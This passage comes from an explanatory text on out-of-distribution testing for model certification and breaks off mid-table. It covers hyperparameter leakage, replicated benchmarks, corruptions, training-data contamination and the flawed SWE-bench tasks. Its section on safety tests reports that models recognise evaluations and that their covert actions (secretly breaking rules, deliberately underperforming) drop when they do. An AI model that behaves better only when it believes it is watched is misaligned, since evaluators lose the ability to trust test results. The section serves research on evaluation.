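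Such a leak can make a method look better than it is. IRM averaged 69.2% over the seven data sets with settings chosen on the test domains, while ordinary training averaged 67.0% with settings chosen on the training domains. Comparing those two figures would suggest an improvement of about two points. But IRM was one point behind when the settings for both methods were chosen on the training domains, and only 0.3 points ahead when they were chosen on the test domains. No method in the study beat the average of ordinary training by more than one point when settings were chosen the same way for both.

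Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used one-fifth of the test domain's data to choose the settings and the other four-fifths to score the result. The extra points therefore came from a model that really was better in that domain, not from luck on particular images. But the developer could not have picked that model without data from the domain, and it may not be better in the next unfamiliar one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that such scores can also be too low, because they allowed only 20 checks against the test domain, which ruled out some options, such as stopping training early.

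Developers can safely choose a model's settings using either the training domains or a further domain kept for that purpose, like the fourth hospital in Camelyon17. Evidence on which is better is mixed. Koh and colleagues found that using a separate, unfamiliar domain worked as well as or better than using data from the training domains. In DomainBed, holding out each training domain in turn did worse than holding out examples from all of them, but most of the difference came from Colored MNIST.

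In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the rotation to models that combine video, sound, text or vibration signals. They trained 7,402 networks and chose settings using only the training domains. They conclude that specialised methods add little to ordinary training. This understates the gain in diagnosing motor faults, where the best method averaged 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%.

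The motor data also show why it matters to rotate which operating condition is left out. Models trained the ordinary way scored 42% when the evaluators left out one condition and 84% when they left out another. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests would have badly misjudged performance under the other condition.

Dong and colleagues also trained a model directly on each test domain to estimate the best achievable score there. Comparing this ceiling with the score from ordinary training helps show how much of a low score is due to the domain's difficulty and how much to its unfamiliarity. When their models had to recognise kitchen activities from video and sound, ordinary training scored 57.5% in the first kitchen, against a ceiling of 60.2%, and 60.7% in the third, against a ceiling of 76.8%. The first kitchen was hard even for a model trained on it, while the third was much harder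 for a model that had not seen it.

Rotation trains a different model for each test domain, and the developer will normally ship yet another model, trained on all the domains together. The scores therefore describe the training method, and D'Amour and colleagues found that models produced by the same method can behave differently in stress tests. For certification, the shipped model still needs its own test on a domain that was not used to build it.

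### Collecting a benchmark afresh

Many developers can use the same public test set for years and choose designs that happen to suit it. Testing their models on a new set built by the same procedure shows whether they still score as well. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a set for ImageNet, and the new set became known as ImageNetV2.

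To build a new ImageNet test set, Recht and colleagues searched Flickr, the source of the original pictures, for images uploaded in about the same period. They mixed some of the original ImageNet pictures with the new candidates and showed them to paid online workers in grids of 48. The workers marked the images that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who marked it is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues then drew ten new images for each of 1,000 classes, matching the selection frequencies of the original pictures, and removed wrongly labelled images by hand.

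Accuracy on these 10,000 images was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original set. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could explain about one point of the difference. Developers' long reuse of the original set is unlikely to have caused the drop, because the models ranked almost the same on both sets and the newer, better models lost slightly less than the older ones.

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder and tested this by drawing two more sets from the same candidate images. All three sets had correct labels.

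| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A detail of the cleaning process therefore moved accuracy by 14 points, although the website, the classes and the models were the same.

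The matching step had a flaw. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that ten or so workers measure an image's selection frequency only roughly. Suppose that some images have a true frequency of 0.5 and others 0.8, and that ten workers judge each one. If the 0.5 images are three times as common among the new candidates, new images that score seven out of ten have an average true frequency of about 0.61. If the 0.8 images are three times as common in the original set, original images with the same score average about 0.75. The new set is therefore harder even though the measured frequencies match. After correcting for this bias, the paper estimates that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remain unexplained.

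A freshly collected test set mostly represents the small, unintended covariate shift between two attempts to sample the same population. Building one requires workers, careful checking and good records of the original process. It can't show how a system would perform in a new country or with a new camera, because its makers try to keep such conditions constant. It is still a useful warning to certifiers, because even a test set that follows the original process as closely as possible can differ enough to turn a pass into a fail.

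### Photographing objects under controlled variation

Photographs from the web tend to show objects from the front and in their usual places, so a model can recognise a kettle by the kitchen around it. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built ObjectNet (2019) to break such associations. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes and told them how to turn each object, where to put it and where to hold the camera. ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. It has no matching training set, so evaluators use it to test models trained on other data.

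The copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues tested were 50 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Position and background account for only part of that difference, because the two sets also contain different mixes of classes and their photographs come from different cameras and homes.

This method represents covariate shift, especially the loss of a shortcut. The labels are reliable because the photographer had the object in hand. However, each picture takes someone's time, and the method only works for objects that people own and can move. A test crew can't move a runway, but it could fly approaches at set angles and times of day.

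Unusual views of objects are far more common in ObjectNet than in daily life. Its score shows how much a model depends on the usual views, but it does not estimate how often the model would fail in everyday use.

### Applying graded corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C (2019) by altering the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They wrote 15 small programs that each damage an image in one way, at five levels of severity. The programs imitate sensor noise, several kinds of blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as heavy compression. Applying every program at every level produces 75 damaged versions of the set, or 3.75 million images. The section on reporting covers how to combine the scores on these versions into one "corruption error".

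The earlier tests on pixelated ImageNet pictures and noisy runway images were of this kind. They compared each damaged image with its clean original, so the damaged images can't have been harder before the damage was added, whereas the new images in Camelyon17 and ImageNetV2 might have been harder from the start.

A corrupted image keeps the clean image's label, on the assumption that the object is still recognisable. This assumption can fail at the highest levels of corruption, so an evaluator should have people check a sample of the images. If nobody can find the runway under the noise, the system should report that no runway is visible. Corruptions that bend or shift the image also move the object, so the evaluator has to adjust a detector's ground-truth bounding boxes to match.

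Corruptions are covariate shifts that are easy to produce, but their main weakness is that they can be unrealistic. Koh and colleagues cite studies in which models withstood corruptions but not a change of data set. In one case, a method that made models more robust on a standard image data set consistently made them less robust on satellite images. They also cite a study in which training with artificial blur improved performance on photographs with real blur. A corruption test is therefore better evidence when it copies a known physical effect at a measured strength, such as the noise of the camera that the aircraft will carry.

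Developers can also train on the corruptions they expect in the test. A good score then shows only that the model handles those corruptions, so the evaluator needs different ones.

### Generating data from a causal model or a simulator

Evaluators can choose the shift exactly if they generate the data themselves. The simplest generators are a few equations that state what causes what. Yu and colleagues give an example with an answer Y, a feature X_inv that causes Y, a feature X_sp that Y causes, and a number E that varies between environments:

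X_inv = random noise with variance E²

Y = X_inv + random noise with variance E²

X_sp = Y + random noise with variance 1

X_sp is a shortcut, like the mark that hospital equipment leaves on a scan. Its usefulness depends on E, whereas the right coefficient for predicting Y from X_inv alone is always 1. Suppose that a developer trains a linear model on plentiful data with E = 1. The best prediction there is the average of the two features, so the model learns to rely on the shortcut for half of its answer. Its mean squared error follows from the equations:

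| Environment | Model that uses both features | Model that uses only X_inv |
|---|---|---|
| E = 1 (training) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| E = 3 | 2.50 | 9.00 |
| E = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Both new environments are out-of-distribution, but the two models rank in opposite order in them. At E = 3, the model with the shortcut still looks better. At E = 0.1, its error is 25 times that of the other model. An evaluator who tested only at E = 3 would conclude that the shortcut was harmless.

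Test data is easy to generate from equations like these, and its labels are perfect. Because the evaluator knows the true cause, they can tell when a method fails to find it. However, these tests don't show whether runway images or patient records follow the same equations.

Simulators come closer to real use. Because the program places every object in the scene, it can label each image automatically. Yu and colleagues list SYNTHIA, a set of computer-generated street scenes, among the test data for models that divide an image into regions such as road and pavement. The runway detector's synthetic test set is also simulated. Once somebody has built the simulator, rare and dangerous situations take no more work to produce than ordinary ones.

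Automatic labels still need checking. A simulator can label a runway as visible when a hill hides it completely. In sets made with image generators, a label is correct only if the generated image matches the request. Yu and colleagues mention one such set, Spawrious, which was made entirely with Stable Diffusion.

A simulator also adds a shift from rendered to real images. Results from the runway detector trained on X-Plane images show that the image source can matter a lot. A failure in simulation is a good reason to look for the same failure in reality, but success is weaker evidence until the developer has compared simulation with reality on matching scenes, for example by rendering the approaches that a test aircraft flew.

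### Sampling the operational design domain

An evaluator can sample test cases from the ODD by giving each of its conditions a range and drawing combinations of values from those ranges. The evaluator can then recreate each case in a simulator or a test flight, or select matching images from existing recordings.

How the evaluator draws the values affects how well the test set covers the ODD. The runway detector's ODD allows distances from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles. If an evaluator draws distances evenly from that range, about half of the images will be from beyond 1.5 miles, where the runway's apparent size varies by about a factor of two. Only 2.7% will be from between 0.08 and 0.16 miles, although the apparent size varies by the same factor there. Drawing distances evenly on a logarithmic scale would give each doubling of apparent size about 19% of the images.

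Testing every combination of six conditions with five levels each would take 15,625 cases, which is feasible in a simulator but not in flight. A well-chosen set of 25 cases can include every pair of levels at least once. It would expose a fault that occurs only when, say, low sun and a steep approach are combined, but it can miss faults that occur only when three or more conditions are combined.

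Random draws can also miss rare combinations of conditions. If a detector fails only when four independent conditions are all in their worst tenth, an average of one random case in 10,000 will trigger the failure, so a test set of 1,000 cases has about a 10% chance of including one.

Sampling from the operational design domain (ODD) mainly represents covariate shift within the approved conditions, including changes in how common each condition is. Real flights are not spread evenly over the ODD, so to estimate the failure rate in service from an evenly drawn test set, the evaluator has to weight each case by how often its conditions occur.

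No plan of this kind covers conditions that the ODD leaves out, such as the image noise that reduced the runway detector's performance the most.

### Does the set test what it claims to?

A test set can be unfamiliar to a model and still contain the shortcuts the model learned in training. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in question answering, where a model picks out the words in a passage that answer a question. Researchers commonly train such models on one data set, SQuAD, and treat a good score on another as proof that they generalise.

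The study compared how models ranked by accuracy on each of five OOD data sets with how they ranked by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer near words from the question. To measure reliance, Štefánik and colleagues split SQuAD's validation questions into those that a shortcut would solve and those that it wouldn't, then calculated how far each model's accuracy fell from the first group to the second.

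They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the model pairs have the same order in both rankings.

| Test data | τ with the shortcut ranking | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 91% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 88% |
| SQuAD validation set (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 85% |
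| SearchQA | 0.25 | 63% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 55% |

Two of the five OOD sets were far worse than the in-distribution test at revealing shortcuts, and NaturalQuestions was hardly better than chance. Even a good correlation did not guarantee a good choice of model. The model that scored highest on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could depend 23% more on shortcuts than the least dependent model.

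To find out why, the team trained new models on the OOD data sets and found that they used the same kinds of shortcut. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA depended on these shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. A shortcut that works in both the training and OOD data sets can raise a model's OOD score. But shared shortcuts cannot fully explain the results, because TriviaQA was among the worst sets for training and the best for testing.

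The exact values of τ deserve some caution because they come from five popular models and others that the team trained, and they cover only shortcuts that were already known. The in-distribution test also had an advantage, because the team measured shortcut reliance on the same SQuAD questions. Even with these limitations, the results undermine the assumption that any second data set is an adequate out-of-distribution test.

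The study's method is useful beyond question answering. Evaluators can build a model that relies on a known shortcut, such as a runway detector trained only on airports with bright white markings, and check whether it fails the proposed test set. If it passes, the test set cannot support a claim that other models are free of the shortcut. Yu and colleagues also question test sets split by convenient labels such as location, because a less obvious split of the same data may produce a larger and more difficult shift.

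### A procedure for a certification test

The work starts with the ways in which service will differ from the training data. Incident reports, maintenance records and the people who will operate the system are better sources for this list than the available benchmarks. Each expected shift then needs its own test data and its own label check. For the runway detector, a plan could look like this:

| Expected shift | Test data | Label check |
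|---|---|---|
| New airports | All images of some airports, held out together | A second person redraws a sample of the boxes |
| Real camera instead of rendered images | Footage from test flights | Compare the boxes with positions from the flight log |
| Sensor noise and poor focus | Corruptions matched to measurements of the camera | Remove images in which people cannot find the runway |
| Unusual distances, angles and light | Cases sampled from the ODD in a simulator | Inspect scenes where terrain could hide the runway |
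| Repainted or rebuilt runways | The most recent images, held out by date | Relabel from current airport charts |

Some test cases should combine shifts, because a weakness appeared with the satellite images only when place and time changed together. Training a comparison model on a little data from each new condition, as Koh and colleagues did with one slide, also helps testers find out how much of any loss in performance comes from the new data being harder.

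Label errors matter more as models improve. If 2% of the labels are wrong and the model is wrong on 1% of cases, the measured error rate will be about 3%, and most of the apparent failures will be label errors. Two people should independently label at least a sample, and the evaluator should settle their disagreements before seeing the model's answers. Otherwise the evaluator may be tempted to correct only the labels that disagree with the model.

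The developer then freezes the model, including its settings, its alert threshold and the software that prepares its inputs, and the evaluator records the pass mark. Otherwise, the developer could train several copies and report only the best test score. In Camelyon17, accuracy at the test hospital varied between otherwise identical training runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. If those scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs would score, on average, almost ten points above the mean. That model might really be better at the test hospital, but it would not necessarily be better at another.

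The last safeguard is to keep the test set secret, preferably held by someone other than the developer. Recht and colleagues found little sign that years of public use had made ImageNet less reliable for ranking models, so secrecy may matter less for a large test set that resembles the training data. DomainBed's results suggest that secrecy matters more when the test domain is unfamiliar, because the training data give the developer little guidance and checking test results even a few times can change which model scores best. For models trained on much of the internet, secrecy also means keeping the test data offline.

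An evaluator can limit how far developers tune a model to the test set by allowing a fixed number of attempts and returning only an overall score. If the model fails and the developer learns which images caused the failure, those images become development data, and the repaired model needs a new test set.

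## What is out of distribution for a model trained on much of the internet?

The runway detector's training set covered 22 runways, so an evaluator can look up whether a test runway is new to the detector. OpenAI trained CLIP, an image-recognition model released in 2021, on 400 million captioned images from the web. Looking at each image for one second would take more than 12 years, and OpenAI never published the collection. Researchers who want a model with known training data usually train their own copies of CLIP on LAION-400M, a public collection of about the same size. Developers of large language models often disclose very little about their training text.

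An evaluator therefore can't just declare a test set OOD for a model trained on much of the internet. ImageNet-Sketch, for example, contains drawings of the kinds of objects in ImageNet, and is OOD for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs. But the web contains many drawings, and a model trained on it may have seen some of the test images.

Contamination means that the training data included test items or near-copies of them. Familiarity means that it included many items of the same kind, such as other drawings, but not the test items themselves.

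Contamination makes a score too high. Suppose a language model can answer 60% of new questions on some subject but 95% of those it saw in training. If a tenth of the test questions leaked into its training data, it will score 63.5%. An evaluator who finds the leaked questions can delete them and get the correct figure of 60%.

Familiarity with a kind of image is harder to correct for, and whether it is a problem depends on what the test is meant to show. A model that has learned from millions of drawings may really be good at drawings, and its score on new ones is then a fair estimate of how well it will do on others. But that score is not evidence of how well it will do on kinds of image that are rare on the web, such as the output of a new infrared camera.

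### How much of CLIP's robustness comes from familiar images?

CLIP does far better on drawings than older models that are equally accurate on photographs. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2023) investigated whether similar images in the training data were the reason. The study found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch drawings in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. CLIP recognised up to 69% of drawings with an almost exact copy in LAION, but only 35% of those without a similar counterpart. This correlation doesn't prove that the copies helped, since simple, conventional drawings may be both easier to recognise and more common on the web.

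To test whether the lookalikes had a causal effect, the team removed them and retrained CLIP. For each test drawing, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that resembled the drawing more closely than that. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. CLIP's accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet would score about 14% if it were equally good on photographs, so the lookalikes explained only about five points of CLIP's 36-point lead.

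However, the deletion removed only close matches to the test images. If the test contained a drawing of a dog, the deletion removed similar drawings of dogs but left drawings of other animals. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) checked a version of the collection from which the earlier team had removed close matches to all six of its test sets. At least 6.4% of the remaining images, or more than 11 million, were sketches, paintings and other stylised pictures, which they call renditions.

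The 2024 team then removed the whole domain. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They set the threshold strictly enough that 98% of the images accepted as photographs were photographs. This left 57 million images. They trained CLIP on these and on mixed collections of the same size, then tested each version on image sets from which they had removed misfiled pictures.

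| Training images (57 million in each case) | Average accuracy on photographs | Average accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs did not reduce it within that range. The true loss may be slightly larger, because up to 2% of the "photographs", or more than a million images, may not have been photographs.

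The two results are compatible. CLIP can recognise a drawing without having trained on a near-copy of it, as long as it has trained on many other drawings. Training on more photographs also slightly reduced the number of renditions CLIP needed to reach a given accuracy.

Both experiments used a small version of CLIP, and the second tested only one boundary between domains. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same pattern for larger models and other domains, but they did not test this. If they are right, a web-trained model's accuracy in a given condition depends heavily on how common that condition is online. A runway detector built on such a model might do well in snow, which people photograph often, and badly on the view from a particular landing camera.

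### Images made to be unfamiliar

Blur, noise and heavy compression were new to models trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet-C was a reasonable OOD test for them. But Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found LAION images with the same defects. They therefore designed six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One replaces small patches of the picture with other pictures of a similar colour. Another breaks the picture into bent vertical lines. They applied each distortion at five strengths to photographs of 16 broad classes, such as birds, boats and chairs.

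To check that the LAION-C images were less familiar than those in ImageNet-C, the team compared both sets with LAION using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images are in a neural network's internal features. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. The team also cites the models' lower accuracy on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because the images may just be harder.

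Another experiment helps separate the two explanations. Li and colleagues took a large CLIP-trained model and trained it further on about 336,000 other images with the same distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before extra training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers covering parts of the picture | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic of other pictures | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
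| Overlapping geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Digital glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2% | 97.8% |

The model was right on 99.8% of undistorted images before the extra training. Much of the accuracy it lost on distorted images was therefore due to lack of practice, because those images still contained the information needed for the right answer. The remaining loss, which is largest for stickers, may reflect real difficulty. Li and colleagues caution that the retrained model probably learned tricks specific to these distortions, so the second column is an upper limit, not a realistic target.

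Li and colleagues also showed distorted images to 19 students for 2.5 seconds each. The best models matched or beat the best students on most distortions, although the students did better than every model on the strongest vertical lines. The researchers conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected input. This is more optimistic than the 2024 finding that web-scale training creates only an illusion of OOD generalisation. But the studies used different models and shifts, and recognising 16 broad classes is easier than recognising hundreds of narrow ones. The comparison with people also favours the models somewhat, because it uses the best of 58 models and the best of only 19 students for each distortion.

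Aircraft cameras don't produce mosaics or stickers, so LAION-C measures only how well a model handles unusual images in general. Because its images are public, they too could end up in training data, and Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on them.

The standard data sets for domain generalisation have a similar problem. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, found that the domains within each data set are close together by a measure of image unfamiliarity, and that CLIP already does well on them without extra training. They argue that these tests may no longer be hard enough. For a harder test, they trained CLIP further on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other data sets, each scored for its distance from ImageNet. CLIP did worse on the more distant sets, with a correlation of −0.76 between distance and performance. Distance between the images alone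 barely correlated with performance (−0.10), while distance between the class names correlated more strongly (−0.61). A test set with new-looking pictures of well-known classes may therefore be a poor guide to performance on new kinds of object. However, the scores only measure distance from ImageNet, and CLIP may have seen many images like those in a "distant" data set during its original training.

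Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget certain domains. They used DomainNet, a collection that includes photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches, and trained CLIP until it could hardly distinguish these pictures from random noise. At the same time, they trained it on 595,000 ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Accuracy on clip art was 53.0%, compared with 67.0% for a copy trained only on the captioned images. This method takes much less compute than training a new model without clip art. But average accuracy on the 33 other data sets also fell, from 49.7% to 45.5%, so the method removed more than the targeted domains. It is uncertain whether the resulting model behaves like one that never saw clip art.

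Shortcuts are hard to trace in web data too, because nobody can label every feature of every image. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started with 11,225 questions about images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. They used GPT-4o and then human reviewers to pick out errors that a misleading feature could explain. For instance, an umbrella can lead a model to answer that it is raining in a sunny scene. They then generated images with and without each feature, and kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

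OpenAI's o3, which was not one of those three models, answered 85.5% of ordinary questions correctly but only 50.0% of those about generated pictures with a misleading feature. Guessing would give 40.7%. Yang and colleagues selected the cases for their difficulty, so these figures don't measure how often such shortcuts cause errors in practice. The tested models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The method is still useful to a certifier because it needs no access to the training data and an operator can apply it to errors from real use.

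### Fresh questions for language models

Evaluators of language models mostly try to rule out contamination by using questions the model cannot have seen. The simplest way is to use questions written after the model's training data ends, such as problems from a recent competition. This works only if the developer states the cutoff date correctly and adds no newer material in later training. Even then, a new question may closely resemble an old one.

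A model may also score lower on questions from after its cutoff because they are harder. An older model, whose training ended before either set of questions appeared, can help to measure this effect. Suppose the newer model scores 70% on competition problems from before its cutoff and 55% on later ones, while the older model scores 50% and 40%. Greater difficulty probably explains about ten points of the newer model's drop, and contamination could explain the other five. This calculation assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores by about the same amount.

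Evaluators can also write a new test that closely matches an old one. GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school-level mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In 2024, Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a new set of similar style and difficulty. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time scored only slightly lower.

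GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple published in the same year, turned GSM8K problems into templates so that evaluators could change the names and numbers automatically. The tested models did worse when only the numbers changed. When the researchers added a clause that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer, accuracy fell by as much as 65%. Leading models now solve nearly all problems at this level, but both designs are still useful. Changing the numbers tests whether a model can apply a method instead of recalling an answer, and adding an irrelevant clause tests whether it can decide which information to use.

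A model that does equally well on an old school mathematics test and a new one written to match it probably did not rely on memorised answers. It may still have benefited from training on similar problems, because the web contains vast numbers of them. The result is therefore evidence of how the model will perform on more school mathematics problems, but weak evidence of how it will perform on, say, the calculations in an unusual engineering manual.

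Another option is to keep the questions private. For GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. This takes a lot of expert time, and outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes. Publishing the questions would let outsiders check them, but future models could then train on them. Yu and colleagues raise the same problem with ObjectNet. No model could have trained on its photographs before they were released, but later collections of web data may include them.

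### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination and faulty marking can undermine the same test. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 public software projects. Each task gives the model a description of a real bug or missing feature, and the project's code from before programmers addressed it. The model passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests, mostly taken from the original fix. AI developers widely reported scores on it until OpenAI advised them to stop in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

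By February 2026, the best score had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI asked software engineers to examine 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole set. For example, some hidden tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features it didn't ask for. If no model could pass the faulty tasks without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without such knowledge would be about 84%, so the leading models had little room left to improve.

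Some models had information about the tasks that was missing from the task descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the approximate software version that introduced the parameter.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns to elicit details that could only have come from training. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task in some cases. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest examples for leaks. The experiment is good evidence that some of the tasks were in the models' training data. It does not show how many points this added to their scores,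 so nobody can correct the old results.

The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI at first recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. After a second audit, OpenAI withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

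The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the whole set. Some of those tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, and models may have passed others through luck or prior knowledge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. This copying happened during testing, so even a complete inspection of the training data would not have revealed it.

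### Safety tests as a different setting

For language models that act on their own, an approval decision may also depend on whether they deceive people, break rules or sabotage work. Evaluators usually test this in invented situations, such as a fictional company where cheating would help the model finish a task. Such a test may differ from real use in the files, the stakes and how obvious the benefit of misbehaving is. These are ordinary distribution shifts, but a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result.

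Test results can be misleading even if a model recognises only some of the tests as tests. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test situations and misbehaves in 0.1% of those, but misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real. The measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 1.1%. In use, where the model takes every situation to be real, the rate will be 5%. As with a held-out test set, more tests of the same kind would not correct the error.

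In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained models to reason about written principles against "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They then ran 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that were unlike the training situations. For o3, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases.

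Here "OOD" means unlike the situations in this particular training. Nobody could establish that the evaluations were unlike everything in o3's original data. Covert actions fell sharply, which would not have happened if the method worked only on its own training examples. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be being tested. When the researchers varied this awareness, increasing it reduced covert actions and decreasing it made them more frequent. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the evaluations.

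The same uncertainty matters for a developer's overall safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend. It treats pervasive misalignment separately from context-dependent misalignment. Pervasive misalignment should appear in almost any good test unless the model hides it, but context-dependent misalignment appears only if the tests include the right contexts, so detecting it is a problem of OOD evaluation.

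Anthropic's claims reflect this difference. It considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment very unlikely, while for context-dependent misalignment it argues that the expected harm is low and that safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access would probably prevent a catastrophe. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than it expects.

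Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or training. They considered the evidence far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

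The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could block or redact the review, but METR states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change. For a certifier, the reason for the low estimate matters as much as the estimate, because an argument from limited capability may not hold for the next model, even if that model gets the same results in behavioural tests.

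Monitoring real use avoids the artificial setting of a test, because the cases come from the conditions the claim covers. But it can start only once people are using the model, and it misses any misbehaviour that the monitor fails to recognise. Evaluators can get part of the benefit earlier by building tests from records of real tasks, with the same tools and files, which leaves fewer signs that the model is being tested.

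### Does "out of distribution" still mean anything?

The term "out of distribution" has arguably lost its meaning for models trained on much of the internet. Their training data are too large to inspect and often secret. A test set that is absent from the training data of one version of a model can be included in that of the next. To get images that were reliably new, Li and colleagues had to invent distortions that almost nobody will encounter.

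Yu and colleagues regard the definition of distribution shift for models trained on much of the internet as an open problem. If a developer takes a model trained on the web, trains it further on photographs and tests it on drawings, the result depends on how the drawings differ from the web data and the photographs combined. Yu and colleagues also cite studies in which training only a simple final layer, with the original model kept fixed, sometimes worked better than retraining the whole network and better than some methods designed for OOD generalisation. In those cases, the score depended more on preserving what the model had already learned than on generalising from the new training data.

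One response is to train every model from scratch, without web data, before comparing methods. This restores a clear definition of "out of distribution", but it is expensive, and the evaluator is no longer testing the model that a developer would submit for approval.

The other response is to define OOD relative to something people can check. For a particular task, it can mean unlike the data the developer used to adapt the model, as in the tests of covert actions and the distances from ImageNet. The developer can show those data to a certifier, although what the model was originally trained on remains unknown. OOD can also mean that the test items did not exist when training ended. This protects against contamination, but the items may still resemble the training data, since new school mathematics problems will look much like old ones.

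A third possibility is to compare the conditions of use with those under which the developer tested the model. The evaluator then does not need to know what was in the web data. A hospital can test a model on its own recent scans, with its own scanners and definition of disease, whether or not similar scans are online. This approach suits certification best because the safety claim is also about conditions of use. However, such a test gives little warning about conditions it did not include. If the model does well on one kind of scan because that kind is common on the web, it may do much worse on a rarer kind, as CLIP did on drawings when its training data contained only photographs.

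Testing by conditions of use also requires someone to write those conditions down. A runway detector has an operational design domain of four clauses, but people use a general-purpose language model for almost anything. A certifier could approve the language model for a narrower job, such as summarising maintenance records for a qualified engineer to check, and require tests on records from workshops whose records the developer did not use when adapting the model.

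## How should out-of-distribution results be reported?

Suppose a developer tests a diagnostic model at four hospitals that supplied none of its training data. The tests give a separate accuracy figure for each hospital, and whether the model passes can depend on how the evaluator combines these figures.

| Hospital | Cases | Errors | Accuracy | 95% margin from sampling cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
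| 1 | 4,000 | 160 | 96% | ±0.6 points |
| 2 | 3,000 | 150 | 95% | ±0.8 points |
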